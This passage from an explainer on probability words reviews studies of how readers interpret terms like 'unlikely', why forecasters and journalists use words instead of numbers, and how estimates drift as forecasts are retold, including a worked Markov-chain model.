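Participants also tended to take "unlikely" as a sign of disagreement. When they imagined a climate scientist in a television discussion calling a 3°C rise "unlikely", 53% thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". When asked to name a sea-level rise that was "unlikely", about 60% picked one outside the range of the projections on the chart. A reader who associates "unlikely" with outcomes that no model predicts has some reason to doubt that the evidence supports the forecast.

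Part of the effect may simply reflect what participants already expected. Someone who expects 3°C of warming, and assumes that most scientists do too, will think that few scientists would agree that it is unlikely. The last experiment is consistent with this. For temperature, the wording changed perceived agreement when the forecast was for low emissions, with warming below what participants expected, but had no clear effect when it was for high emissions. For winter rainfall in Britain, the wording made no significant difference overall. However, the effect persisted when the researchers controlled for participants' beliefs about climate change, which counts against this explanation. The different wordings of the 3°C forecast did not change how concerned people felt.

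Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases such as "a small probability" for unlikely outcomes that the evidence supports, and "unlikely" only for claims that readers can safely ignore. This advice seems sensible for a risk of 20%. For a risk of one in a million, "a small probability" might draw more attention than the risk deserves, and these experiments didn't test risks that small.

### "A 10% chance that it could happen"

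Writers sometimes put a possibility word after a number, as headlines about an AI forecast did in September 2026. "A 10% chance that X could happen" has two possible meanings. "Could" may be padding, in which case the probability of X is 10%. Or the writer may mean a 10% probability that X is possible at all. The probability of X itself is then

P(X) = P(X is possible) × P(X | X is possible)

since X has no chance of happening if it is impossible.

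Suppose a dam can fail only if it has a hidden crack. Engineers put the chance of a crack at 10% and think a cracked dam would have a 50% chance of failing this winter. There is a 10% chance that the dam could fail, but only a 5% chance (0.10 × 0.50) that it will. If a cracked dam had only a 2% chance of failing, the overall chance would be 0.2%. On this reading of "could", 10% is the highest the chance of failure can be, and it is that high only if a cracked dam is certain to fail.

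The second meaning is natural for the dam because "could" describes a physical condition that the engineers are unsure about. It is stranger when "could" means only that the speaker can't rule something out, because speakers usually know what they can't rule out. The philosopher Moss (2015) treats such combinations as central evidence for a theory of how words about uncertainty work when one is nested inside another, but the linguist Portner (2012), in *Comments on Moss's paper*, was not convinced that the crucial examples are grammatical or have a nested meaning.

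The nearest experiments on what readers understand used two words instead of a number and a word. Qiu and Ferreira (2022), in *He May Certainly Have Forgotten*, reasoned that if people interpret one word inside the other, changing the order should change the meaning. In three experiments, participants' probability judgments showed no effect of order. A shorter account with the same title adds that people generally understood the two words together to express an intermediate degree of certainty, different from that of either word alone.

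Adding a second possibility word can make a speaker seem less committed to a claim. In *Linguistic and Social Meaning Match*, Liu and Rotter (2025) tested 104 Americans and found that participants thought a speaker who used "may possibly" was less committed than one who used "may", although many linguists have held that the two mean the same. In *A register approach to modal (non-)concord in English*, Rotter and Liu (2025) again found a difference in commitment between doubled and single expressions.

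These results suggest two ways readers might interpret "a 10% chance that X could happen". Their estimates may end up above 10% if they blend that number with the 40% or so they take "could" to mean, or below 10% if "could" makes the forecaster sound less committed. No published experiment appears to have tested a percentage followed by "could", so nobody knows which effect is stronger, or whether most readers just remember the 10%.

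## Why do speakers and journalists replace numbers with words?

People generally prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words. Erev and Cohen (1990) called this the preference paradox in *Verbal versus numerical probabilities*. A patient who wants a percentage from the surgeon may tell the family only that the operation will "probably" work. A number can therefore be lost the first time someone passes it on, even if everyone who hears the estimate later would have preferred the number.

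Weather forecasters are an extreme example of people who use words instead of numbers. *How Likely is That Chance of Thunderstorms?* (Lenhardt, Cross and colleagues, 2020) examined 8,900 tweets about severe weather from local offices of the US National Weather Service. When the forecasters expressed a probability, they used words 99.9% of the time. Their most common word was "possible", and they combined words with numbers in only 0.08% of the tweets, according to Cross, Lenhardt and Ripberger's poster on the same data.

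Forecasters may describe tornado risk in words because they have little numerical guidance about exactly where a tornado will strike. Rosen, Krocak and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Probability Information in Hurricane Forecasts*, therefore looked at hurricanes, for which forecasters have much more numerical guidance. They collected 2,138 tweets in which the National Hurricane Center, local weather offices and television broadcasters gave probabilistic forecasts of four hurricanes in 2017 and 2018. Only 18 contained a numerical probability, and none of those came from the Hurricane Center.

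Rosen and colleagues conclude that a lack of available numbers doesn't explain why the tweets used words. But they note that hurricane probabilities usually apply to a single point on the map, which makes them awkward to state for a whole region. They also coded only the text, so a percentage on an attached map didn't count. And almost half the tweets used some form of "expect", which a forecaster may write without having a particular number in mind. Even so, the tweets didn't match what the public wanted. In a survey of American adults, 73% wanted both words and numbers, 13% numbers alone and 14% words alone.

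### Ease and vague beliefs

Speakers often use words because they have no number in mind. Someone who thinks a friend will probably come to dinner has usually never considered whether the chance is 70% or 80%, and working it out takes effort. Some psychologists argue that people naturally think about uncertainty in words, and that forcing them to give numbers makes mistakes more likely.

A number can also seem more precise than the evidence allows. If a geologist has seen only a few eruptions of a volcano, "a 23% chance" suggests a calculation that nobody could have done. In 1995, Budescu and Wallsten proposed the congruence principle, which holds that people want a statement to be about as precise as its subject permits.

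A forecaster's uncertainty is a good reason to be imprecise, but a weaker reason to use words. The forecaster can give a range, such as "between 10 and 40%", which shows how large the uncertainty is. Someone who hears "unlikely" has to guess both the probability and how sure the forecaster is of it.

Some forecasters avoid percentages because they expect the public to react badly to them. The meteorologist Jeff Haby writes that many people associate percentages with "gambling and guess work". He suggests replacing a 40 to 60% chance of thunderstorms with "scattered" storms, and a chance below 20% with "isolated" ones. These words usefully describe what the storms will look like, but a reader may not realize that "scattered" is supposed to express a probability.

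Rosen and colleagues showed people imitation hurricane tweets and asked them to rate how reliable each one seemed on a five-point scale. On average, people rated the number-only versions 0.16 to 0.40 points higher than the word-only versions, so the study gave no sign that numbers make a forecast seem like guesswork. However, the comparison didn't fully isolate the effect of numbers, because at least one numerical tweet also contained more information. The word-only version gave "a chance" of hurricane-force winds, while its numerical counterpart gave "a 50% chance".

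### Softening bad news

Politeness is another reason to choose a vague or weak word. According to politeness theory, speakers try to protect the hearer's feelings and their own reputation as well as to inform. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* (Sirota and Juanchich, 2015) tested this on speakers, whereas most earlier research had tested it on hearers.

Researchers asked 132 Americans to imagine giving a friend bad news. In one scenario, the friend's newly bought second-hand car had a 50% chance of breaking down, and in the other, the friend's shares had a 50% chance of losing their value. Participants chose one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", with "evenly probable" in the middle. They then explained their choice, and later gave the number that each phrase meant to them.

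In 110 of the 264 answers (42%), people said they had tried to be tactful, or to be cautious in case they were wrong. The table combines the two scenarios and leaves out 18 answers that gave another reason. The last column comes from a statistical model that uses each person's own numbers for the phrases.

| What the speaker was trying to do | Answers | Chose a phrase below "evenly probable" | Chose "evenly probable" | Chose a phrase above it | Average probability conveyed |
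|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the probability they had in mind | 136 | 10% | 56% | 35% | 57% |
| Be tactful | 69 | 39% | 29% | 32% | 51% |
| Be cautious in case they were wrong | 41 | 44% | 20% | 37% | 46% |

Tactful and cautious speakers conveyed lower probabilities than speakers who only wanted to inform, as the theory predicts. But tactful speakers came closest to the true 50% on average, because those who only wanted to inform tended to exaggerate. The tactful speakers' average was close only because their high and low choices canceled out. Fewer than a third of them chose the phrase that meant 50%, compared with over half of those who only wanted to inform.

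In the car scenario, some cautious speakers understated the risk of a breakdown and others exaggerated it. The first group presumably worried that the friend would blame them for a false alarm, and the second that the friend would blame them if the car broke down without enough warning. Four people wrote that they had deliberately exaggerated to be on the safe side.

The participants had to use words, so the experiment shows how politeness affects which phrase people choose, not whether it makes them abandon numbers. It might do that too, because a speaker who knows that the chance is 50% can soften "evenly probable" to "slightly probable" without feeling dishonest, whereas changing 50% to 35% would plainly be false.

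Hearers also misjudge how often speakers do this. In earlier experiments, hearers thought that speakers giving bad news were mainly protecting themselves, but most of Sirota and Juanchich's speakers said they were trying to inform. The speakers in the earlier experiments were experts, which may explain some of the difference. A hearer who raises the estimate to correct for tact will overestimate the probability if the speaker was being frank.

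### Reputation after a miss

When an event that a forecaster called "unlikely" happens, the word protects the forecaster from blame less well than a number would. Even so, critics of official forecasts have long suspected that forecasters choose words to escape blame, since a word doesn't commit them to a figure that critics can check.

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark had 291 people read about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described lava extending 3.5 km as "unlikely", as having a "20% likelihood", or with both expressions in either order. Participants rated the volcanologist's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had traveled farther than 3.5 km.

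The volcanologist lost credibility in every version, least with the number alone and most with the word alone. People also judged the prediction more incorrect when it used the word, even though an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. In two further experiments, Jenkins and colleagues found that a range such as 10–30% also protected credibility. Before people learned the outcome, the wording made no consistent difference, as in the same researchers' earlier *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty*.

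In all these scenarios the less probable outcome occurred. Two later experiments, with 258 and 601 people from Canada and the United States, included forecasts that turned out well. Some participants read a financial adviser's forecast that a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially, or had about a 20% chance of doing so (25% in the second experiment). Others read that it was "likely" to rise, or had a 70 or 75% chance. Everyone then read that they had followed the implied advice, and learned whether the stock had gone up or down.

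| Forecast | What the stock did | More credible adviser |
|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" or 20–25% | Rose | The one who gave a number |
| "Unlikely" or 20–25% | Fell | The one who said "unlikely" |
| "Likely" or 70–75% | Rose | No clear difference |
| "Likely" or 70–75% | Fell | No clear difference |

Directionality explains this pattern well. Investors hear "unlikely" as advice not to buy, and they credit or blame the adviser for it. "A 20% chance" is less clearly advice for or against buying. "Likely" and "a 70% chance" both sound like advice to buy, which may be why the wording made no difference in that case. Some caution is needed because people in the second experiment put "unlikely" at 48% on average, more than twice the usual figure, so some of them had probably misunderstood the question.

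If an adviser's 20% forecasts are accurate, the event doesn't happen four times out of five, and each time audiences give the adviser slightly more credit for having said "unlikely" than for having said "20%". When the event does happen, the word harms the adviser's credibility more than the number would have. A stock adviser might reasonably accept that tradeoff, but a volcanologist probably shouldn't, because a single missed eruption could destroy a city. The experiments measured how audiences react, so they don't show that forecasters choose words to protect their reputations. Forecasters may not know that audiences react this way.

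### Persuasion

*Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that a motive can make people switch from numbers to words. The researchers suspected that many people who want to persuade are reluctant to lie. Suppose the true chance of an event is 57% and a speaker wants others to think it is higher. The speaker would be lying to say "66%" but could defend saying "it is probable", which may leave the audience with the same impression. In Kucharski's quiz, the median reader took "probable" to mean 75%.

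The first experiment had 500 senders and 500 receivers, all adults in the United States. Each sender saw on a slider what share of the balls in a box were red, and had to tell a receiver the chance of drawing a red one. The slider had no printed figure, so that it wouldn't push senders toward using numbers, but most could read it accurately. Each sender did this eight times, with chances from 2% to 98%.

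The researchers varied the sender's incentive from message to message. In a third of cases, the sender was more likely to win a bonus if the receiver guessed a high chance, and in another third if the receiver guessed a low one. In the rest, the sender did best if the receiver guessed accurately. Receivers always did best by guessing accurately.

To compare exaggeration in words with exaggeration in numbers, Thaler and colleagues had about half the senders prepare two versions of every message. Senders filled in a percentage in one and picked one of 13 expressions, such as "improbable" or "almost certain", for the other, then chose which version they would rather send. A computer sent the preferred version half the time and picked a version at random the other half, so senders had a reason to take both seriously. Afterward, they estimated what number other participants would attach to each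 expression, and won a bonus if they came close to the average.

Senders chose words rather than numbers only 14% of the time when they wanted the receiver to be accurate, compared with 35% when they wanted a high guess and 40% when they wanted a low one.

Senders were mostly honest when they wrote numbers. Even when they had a reason to exaggerate upward, only 26% of their percentages were more than three points too high, compared with 49% of their verbal messages by the same measure. Average exaggeration differed by only about two points between words and numbers, because a minority of senders lied heavily in both. But senders who preferred words slanted them considerably more than their numbers. Senders also chose words more often when the truth was unfavorable to them, and those who were better with numbers were more likely to switch to words when they had something to gain.

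The remaining senders chose between an exact percentage and a ten-point range, such as "between 55 and 65 percent". They picked the range 22% of the time when they wanted accuracy and just over half the time when they wanted to persuade. This suggests that words appeal largely because they are imprecise. If the true chance is 57%, a sender can truthfully say "between 55 and 65 percent" but not "60%".

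Receivers' guesses were 22.7 points higher when the sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one, and words shifted guesses more than numbers did. The half of receivers who knew what their sender stood to gain still didn't correct for it enough.

In a second experiment, academic researchers told government policymakers the size of an effect found in a real study, rather than a probability. They could give a number or use a phrase such as "the effect was substantial". The researchers chose words 13% of the time when they wanted the policymaker to be accurate, and 29 percentage points more often when they gained from a high estimate. Policymakers paired with researchers who gained from a high estimate gave estimates 22% higher, though the statistical evidence for this difference was fairly weak.

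In these experiments, people who had clear information and wanted to be understood nearly always chose numbers, which also counts against the preference paradox as a general rule. This fits the idea that speakers use words when their own beliefs are vague. In *Variability in the interpretation of probability phrases used in Dutch news articles*, Willems, Albers and Smeets note that other researchers have also challenged the paradox, citing a 2019 study in which people favored words overall but preferred numbers in some contexts.

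Persuasion does not explain most uses of words either. Even senders with something to gain chose the number 60 to 65% of the time. Hurricane forecasters, who used words in 99% of their messages, were more likely following the customs of their profession than trying to persuade. Rosen and colleagues suggest that a lack of training in presenting numbers also contributes.

### Stronger words for worse weather

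A forecaster may also exaggerate for the public's benefit. Ignoring a warning of a deadly flood does much more harm than preparing for a flood that never comes. A forecaster who worries that people will ignore a warning has a reason to choose a stronger word when the possible damage is worse.

*Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies with 363 weather professionals from Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam. Each forecaster read a numerical probability of some impact and issued a warning by clicking on a grid, with rows for likelihood, from very low to high, and columns for severity, from minimal to severe. The forecasters could therefore show that an impact was severe without changing its likelihood. Overall, they still put severe impacts in higher likelihood rows than minor impacts with the same probability.

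The differences between countries were not consistent across the two studies. In the pilot study, forecasters in the Philippines raised the likelihood for severe impacts and those in Indonesia did not. In the main study, forecasters in Indonesia raised it and those in the Philippines did not. Vietnamese forecasters showed the strongest effect, and Malaysian forecasters showed no clear effect.

Forecasters may have disagreed with the researchers about which impacts were severe. When Liefgreen and colleagues used the forecasters' own severity ratings, higher severity ratings were associated with higher likelihood ratings in all four countries. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because a forecaster who was more alarmed by a scenario might have given higher ratings on both scales.

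Forecasters tend to choose stronger words for worse outcomes in public warnings, whereas speakers in earlier one-to-one experiments chose weaker ones, apparently to soften the news. A public warning has no single listener to comfort, and the people who issue it want the public to act. If readers also attach a higher probability to the same word when the outcome is bad, as in Harris and Corner's experiments, the estimate rises both when the forecaster picks the word and when the reader interprets it.

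### What news reports lose

There are few good measurements of how often journalists turn numbers into words. One of the closest comes from Rosen and colleagues' hurricane sample, in which television broadcasters used words alone in 99% of their 1,620 messages. However, the Hurricane Center's own tweets contained no numerical probabilities, so broadcasters who relied on those tweets had none to replace.

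Willems and colleagues asked 881 Dutch speakers what percentage each of 29 expressions of probability or frequency meant, using expressions that each appeared at least 100 times on the popular Dutch news site nu.nl. They put every expression into a neutral sentence, such as one about an unnamed team winning a match.

The averages resemble the English ones, at 75% for the Dutch word for "likely" and 16% for "unlikely". Readers again varied widely, and the middle 90% of answers for "probable" ranged from 41 to 86%. None of the 29 expressions reliably conveyed even odds, since words such as "maybe" and "possible" drew many answers of 50% but also many much lower ones. The 226 participants who were statisticians or regularly did statistical analyses disagreed about as much as everyone else. The sample came largely from Twitter and was highly educated, and Willems and colleagues suspect that a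 more varied group would have disagreed even more. They measured how readers interpret the words, so their results don't show whether the journalists at nu.nl started with a number.

A journalist can change a probability in several ways, with different consequences. Suppose a forecaster says there is a 30% chance that a river will flood a town on Friday.

| Change | What the article says | Effect on the estimate |
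|---|---|---|
| Drop the number | There is a chance that the river will flood the town | The sentence is true but fits almost any probability |
| Drop the hedge | The river will flood the town | A 30% chance becomes a certainty |
| Choose a stronger word | The river is likely to flood the town | The typical reader hears about 75% |

Dropping the number can mislead readers even when the journalist copies the forecaster's word exactly. The IPCC's climate reports use "very likely" for probabilities of 90 to 100%. When a newspaper prints the phrase without this definition, readers typically take it to mean about 85%, which is below the IPCC's range.

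In her classic study *Accommodating Science* (1986), the rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock compared scientific papers with popular articles about the same research. The popular articles tended to leave out qualifications, which made the findings sound more certain. She connected this to the writers' different purposes. A scientist has to defend a claim to skeptical colleagues, while a magazine writer wants to show readers why it is exciting or useful. She made similar comparisons in a later talk on the "Grammar of Hedging", described in the UC Davis Humanities Institute's *Ethics vs. Overstatement*.

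Fahnestock closely compared selected passages rather than a representative sample, so her work shows how hedges disappear but not how often. It also concerns claims about scientific discoveries, which may lose their hedges more easily than forecasts do. An editor who changes "these results suggest" to "scientists have found" may hardly notice the difference, while turning "a 30% chance of flooding" into "the town will flood" is a much more obvious mistake.

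An honest journalist is more likely to drop the number than to print a false one. Dropping it can still lose information that readers can't recover. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a flood at 1%, 5% and 15%, and newspapers report each forecast as "a small chance". A reader who takes the phrase to mean 10% has an estimate that is ten times the first forecast, twice the second and two-thirds of the third. Knowing exactly how people use "small chance" wouldn't help the reader tell the forecasts apart, because the three reports are identical.

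The difference could easily matter to the town. If a flood would do $100 million of damage and a $3 million barrier would prevent it, the expected damage without the barrier is $1 million at a 1% chance, $5 million at 5% and $15 million at 15%. On those figures alone, the barrier is worth building at 5% or 15% but not at 1%. If a forecaster lowered the estimate from 15% to 1%, the local paper could still report "a small chance" of flooding, and readers of the report couldn't tell that the estimate had changed.

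## What happens to a probability over several retellings?

A forecast often passes through several people before it reaches the public. An analyst's 20% might become "a small chance" in a summary, 15% in a briefing about the summary, and "a real risk" in a news story about the briefing. Each conversion can introduce an error. If people err upward as often as downward, the average estimate stays close to the original, although individual readers may end up with very different estimates. If most people err in the same direction, small errors add up, so five retellings that each add three percentage points turn a 10% forecast into 25%.

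Researchers study this with *retelling chains*, in which each participant receives the previous participant's version of a message and passes on their own. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced the method in 1932. As Kreiss, Franke and Degen (2019) recount in *Uncertain evidence statements and guilt perception in iterative reproductions of crime stories*, Bartlett's stories lost much of their information and moved closer to what the retellers already believed. In later chains, whole messages about a risk became more negative with each retelling, especially on topics that people dread. A more negative message doesn't necessarily state a higher probability, so other experiments have tracked the probability itself.

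### The probability escalation effect

In *Subjective Probability Increases Across Communication Chains*, Harris, Kau and Liefgreen (2024) reported four studies in which the probability of an event passed through five to seven groups of people. Participants in one group read a verbal probability expression and gave a number for it, then participants in the next group read a number and gave an expression. Each person received one earlier participant's answer rather than an average, so an unusual answer could affect everyone further along that chain.

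The severity effect occurs both when people read a probability word and when they choose one, so it could push a probability up at every stage. Suppose one person reads that a serious flood is "unlikely" and writes 20%. A second person reads 20%, thinks of the damage and writes "quite possible". A third takes that to mean 45%, which is more than double the first figure, although nobody has made an obvious mistake.

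The probabilities of severe events rose along the chains, but so did those of events that were not severe, and even of good events. Harris and colleagues named this general rise the *probability escalation effect*. Severity can't explain why good events came to seem more probable. Neither can caution, because someone who exaggerates a danger so that others will prepare for it has no such reason to exaggerate the chance of a pleasant outcome.

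After ruling out some other explanations, Harris and colleagues concluded that messages probably direct attention to the event happening. Someone who reads that a team has a 25% chance of winning thinks about the team winning and why it might. That person then describes the chance a little more strongly than the message did, and the next person does the same. This idea is related to directionality, but it concerns which event the message is about as well as which phrase describes its probability.

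A forecaster who gives the team a 25% chance of winning could equally well say that it has a 75% chance of losing. If attention causes the rise, the chance of winning should rise in a chain that starts with the first wording but fall in a chain that starts with the second, because there the chance of losing would rise. A general tendency to exaggerate good or bad news would not produce that pattern. Harris and colleagues arrived at their explanation partly by elimination, so comparing the two chains directly would be a useful test.

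Participants in these studies had to convert the probability between numbers and words at every stage. In ordinary life, someone who hears "25%" can repeat it unchanged. The studies therefore show what repeated conversion does to an estimate, but not how often people convert estimates when they have the choice.

### Words compared with numbers

Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler let people retell forecasts without making them switch between words and numbers. They presented the experiment on a conference poster in 2021. It used 24 statements from official documents on politics, the environment, public health and the economy. One statement said that Russia was developing a missile to destroy satellites, and gave the probability that the missile would be operational within three years. The researchers wrote each probability in one of six formats:

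| Format | Example for a probability of 75% |
|---|---|
| Word | It is likely |
| Number | It has a 75% chance |
| Range | It has a 70–80% chance |
| Word and number | It is likely (75% chance) |
| Word and range | It is likely (70–80% chance) |
| Number and range | It has a 75% (70–80%) chance |

Each of the 204 participants took one of four positions in a chain. People in the first position read the original messages and retold them, and those in later positions read only the retellings from the position before. Everyone received 12 messages, half of which had started at 25% and half at 75%.

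Using words more than doubled the odds that a retold message would differ from the original, while purely numerical formats cut those odds to between a third and a half. The distortion grew along the chain when the message contained only a word. In the other five formats, including those that combined a word with a number, it stayed about the same from the first position to the fourth, although people who received a number still made mistakes.

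Low probabilities changed more than high ones. The poster gives a coefficient of 16.25 for messages that started at 25%, with an interval from about 11 to 22. For messages that started at 75%, it was −4.14, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. If these coefficients are in percentage points, as they appear to be, a typical forecast of 25% ended up at about 41% and one of 75% at about 71%.

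That pattern fits neither of the two simplest accounts of drift very well. Under escalation, both forecasts should rise. If people instead move every estimate toward the middle of the scale, the low forecast should rise and the high one should fall by a similar amount. The two accounts therefore differ only on the high forecast, which hardly moved in this experiment.

Perhaps retelling both pulls forecasts toward the middle and escalates them. If the pull moved each forecast by about 10 points and escalation added about 6 points to both, the low forecast would rise by 16 points and the high one would fall by 4. Other explanations would produce the same figures. For example, people usually take "likely" to mean about 75%, so a 75% forecast restated as "likely" should change little.

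Independent evidence supports the pull toward the middle, at least in a single conversion. In its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the European Food Safety Authority reviewed research in which readers of the IPCC's probability words overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones.

The poster provides limited evidence. About 50 people took each position, and the experiment tested only two starting values. It is not among the studies in Salmen's doctoral thesis, *Communication as a Meta-Theory for Judgment and Decision-Making* (2023), and no full paper seems to have followed. The difference between words and numbers is fairly convincing, because the statistical evidence is strong and the result agrees with what people do in single conversions. The difference between low and high starting values needs a larger experiment with more starting values,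 particularly below 25%.

Very small probabilities may well drift upward for a simpler reason, since careless errors near zero tend to raise the average. A chain of retellings about a rare event would probably begin with an overestimate like the one Büchter and colleagues found after a single conversion, and later retellers could add to it.

### A model of repeated conversion

A small model with invented numbers shows how forecasts that start far apart can end up at the same average. Suppose a forecast can only be 10%, 40% or 75%. In each round, one person puts the number into words and another turns the words back into a number. The table gives the chance of each result.

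| Value before the round | Chance of 10% afterward | Chance of 40% afterward | Chance of 75% afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 40% | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

Most forecasts survive a round unchanged. A forecast of 10% keeps its value seven times out of ten, but its average after one round is already

0.70 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% + 0.05 × 75% = 20.75%

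To work out the second round, apply the table again to each possible result of the first. A forecast can be at 10% after two rounds because it stayed there both times, or because it moved away and came back. The chance is

0.70 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.53

The same calculation gives a chance of 0.335 for 40% and 0.135 for 75%, so the average after two rounds is about 28.8%. Continuing in this way produces the following averages:

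| Starting value | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After very many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.8% | 28.8% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| 40% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| 75% | 64.8% | 58.5% | 54.4% | 46.8% |

The lowest and highest forecasts start 65 points apart. After one round their averages are 44 points apart, then 30, then 20, so about a third of the gap disappears each time. After ten rounds they are only about one point apart, and someone who hears the forecast learns almost nothing about what the forecaster believed. Any starting value would lead to the same average of 46.8%, because that average depends only on the retellers' habits shown in the first table.

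An average can also misrepresent what individual readers think. Three rounds after a forecast of 10%, the average estimate would be 34.6%, but 43% of readers would still think the forecast was 10%, 36% would think it was 40%, and 21% would think it was 75%.

Mathematicians call a process like this a *Markov chain*, which means that the next value depends only on the current one. Griffiths, Lewandowsky and Kalish (2013), in *The Effects of Cultural Transmission Are Modulated by the Amount of Information*, studied a more general version in which each person combines the message with their own prior expectations. If x₀ is the starting value and μ is what people expected before they heard anything, the average after n people is

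μ + cⁿ(x₀ − μ)

Here c is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much of the message each retelling preserves. The more information a message contains, the closer c is to 1, and the more slowly the final value approaches people's expectations. After five retellings, 59% of the original difference from μ remains if c is 0.9, but only 3% if c is 0.5.

Griffiths and colleagues tested the prediction about speed with a task unrelated to probability. Participants learned from examples how the height of one bar depended on the length of another, and each participant's answers became the next one's examples. The first person in every chain learned that longer bars went with lower ones, the opposite of what people tend to expect. When each person saw four examples, all five chains switched to the expected pattern, the fastest after one person and the slowest after ten. When each person saw 40, three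 of five chains still had the original pattern after eleven people. A word such as "unlikely" conveys less about a forecast than "22%" does, so this theory would lead us to expect errors to build up faster in words, as Salmen and colleagues found.

The three-value model's least realistic assumption is probably that everyone converts the forecast. If people instead copied the number exactly in half of the rounds, the average of a 10% forecast would reach 24% after three rounds rather than 34.6%. It would still approach 46.8%, but about half as fast.

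The model also can't reproduce escalation in high probabilities. Its highest value is 75%, so a forecast that starts there can only stay or fall. Adding a value of 95% would let it rise. But as long as forecasts can move in both directions between all the values, the chain still approaches a fixed average, and a forecast that starts above that average has to come down eventually. The finding of Harris and colleagues doesn't contradict this if most of their chains started below the average that people's habits lead to. Starting chains at 90% or 95% would be the best test of whether escalation has an upper limit.

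### Retelling in people's own words

Outside these experiments, people rarely pass on a probability by itself. They retell a whole forecast, with its reasons and details, and have to remember the probability along with the rest. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) studied what information is preserved when people retell forecasts aloud, in experiments with more than 5,000 participants. An earlier version of their paper, *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, circulated in 2024 as *Lost in Transmission*.

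In the main experiment, 540 Americans listened to two short forecasts, one about home prices in an unnamed city and one about an unnamed retailer's revenue. Each forecast predicted a rise for some participants and a fall for others. The researchers also varied how reliable the forecast seemed. In some recordings the speaker said "definitely" and was "highly confident", while in others the speaker said "possibly" and was "not at all confident". Other versions also varied the speaker's sources, credentials and fluency.

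Participants then recorded a voice message about each forecast. They could win a $20 bonus if their message changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original had. Another 1,510 people heard either an original or a retelling, and said what the forecaster had predicted and how likely the prediction was to be roughly right.

Graeber and colleagues measured what was lost by comparing how far apart listeners' answers were for the contrasting versions. The figures below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary.

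| What the researchers varied | Difference among people who heard the original | Difference among people who heard a retelling | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the forecast was for a rise or a fall | 1.37 | 0.88 | About 35% |
| How reliable the forecast seemed | 1.18 | 0.12 | About 90% |

After a single retelling, listeners could usually tell what the forecaster had predicted but had almost no idea how much to trust it. Nearly all the voice messages mentioned the prediction, but only 30 to 45% said anything about its reliability, even when the researchers counted a single "might" as a mention. Some people talked for longer than the original speaker, adding detail about the housing market, and still left out how sure the speaker had been, so lack of time doesn't explain the omission.

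After retelling, listeners thought the confident forecasts were less reliable and the hesitant ones more reliable, by similar amounts, so average perceived reliability did not change. This affected what people believed about the economy. Those who heard the originals changed their minds about twice as much after a reliable forecast as after an unreliable one, while those who heard retellings changed their minds by nearly the same amount after both.

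Stating confidence as a number did not prevent it from being lost in retelling. In a further experiment, the speakers predicted a change of about 8 or 10% and said they were either more than 90% confident or only 10% confident. About 45% of retellers repeated the size of the predicted change, but only 25% repeated the confidence figure. Among people who heard the originals, the two confidence figures led to reliability ratings 44 points apart on a scale from 0 to 100. Retelling removed 89% of this difference, which would leave about five points.

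By contrast, numbers survived well in the experiment by Salmen and colleagues, possibly because participants passed on short written statements whose main point was the probability. In Graeber and colleagues' recordings, the main point was that revenue would fall, and the confidence figure was a comment on it. A probability may survive better in "there is a 10% chance that revenue will fall" than in "revenue will fall, though I'm only 10% confident", because a reteller who forgets the last part of the second sentence turns a 10% chance into a plain prediction. Neither experiment compared the two wordings.

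Kreiss and colleagues used written stories and longer chains. They wrote short news articles about five crimes, each ending with a sentence that called the evidence against the suspects either overwhelming or too weak for quick conclusions. Students read an article, clicked to hide it and rewrote it from memory for the next student. The analysis covered 50 chains of five retellings. Afterward, 4,573 other people each read one version and rated it.

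The average article shrank from 159 words to 25. One article was about two boys arrested for destroying beehives. In one chain, the first student raised the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 but kept the point about evidence, writing that the boys "seem guilty". A student in the fifth generation wrote only that two children had been arrested and faced up to ten years in jail.

Words such as "allegedly" and "about" disappeared even faster than the rest of the text, but the suspects didn't look guiltier to readers. Readers thought strong evidence was weaker with each retelling, by about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, but their ratings of the suspects' guilt stayed about the same when the evidence had been weak. The two versions of each story therefore grew more alike, though readers of the fifth retelling could still tell them apart to some extent.

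A message with fewer hedges does not always sound more certain. A student who leaves out "allegedly" may also leave out the police statement that the evidence is overwhelming, and the reader must then rely on general beliefs about people the police arrest. In the stories with weak evidence, more hedging in the retellings lowered readers' estimates of how strongly the *author* believed the suspects were guilty, but had no clear effect on how guilty the readers themselves thought the suspects were.

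Escalation appeared in all four studies by Harris and colleagues, but not in two experiments that used whole messages. The most plausible reason is that people who only convert a probability have only the event to think about. Someone who retells a story can leave out the probability altogether, and the next reader then estimates it from their own expectations.

### Why retellers leave out the uncertainty

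Participants in Graeber and colleagues' experiments left out reliability even though they rated it about as useful for winning the bonus as the prediction itself. They also remembered it, and when asked after the recordings, they could distinguish reliable from unreliable forecasts as well as people who had just heard the originals. When another group could choose to be paid for passing on either the prediction or its reliability, 62% chose reliability.

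Graeber and colleagues concluded that reliability didn't come to mind while people were speaking. To test this, they put a reminder in large red letters on the recording screen that people's bonus depended equally on the prediction and its reliability. Nearly 80% of people then mentioned reliability. The loss of reliability information fell to 39%, compared with 65% in a similar experiment without the reminder, but the loss of information about the prediction rose from 40% to 53%, perhaps because people who spent more time on one part said less about the other.

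People get little practice at conveying certainty in everyday conversation because they are rarely asked about it. Graeber and colleagues used a language model to find 70,974 questions in 1,251 recorded British conversations. Only 102 were about how certain or reliable the answer was. Of the 19,863 questions about things the other person could know only secondhand, such as the news or a weather forecast, two were about certainty or reliability.

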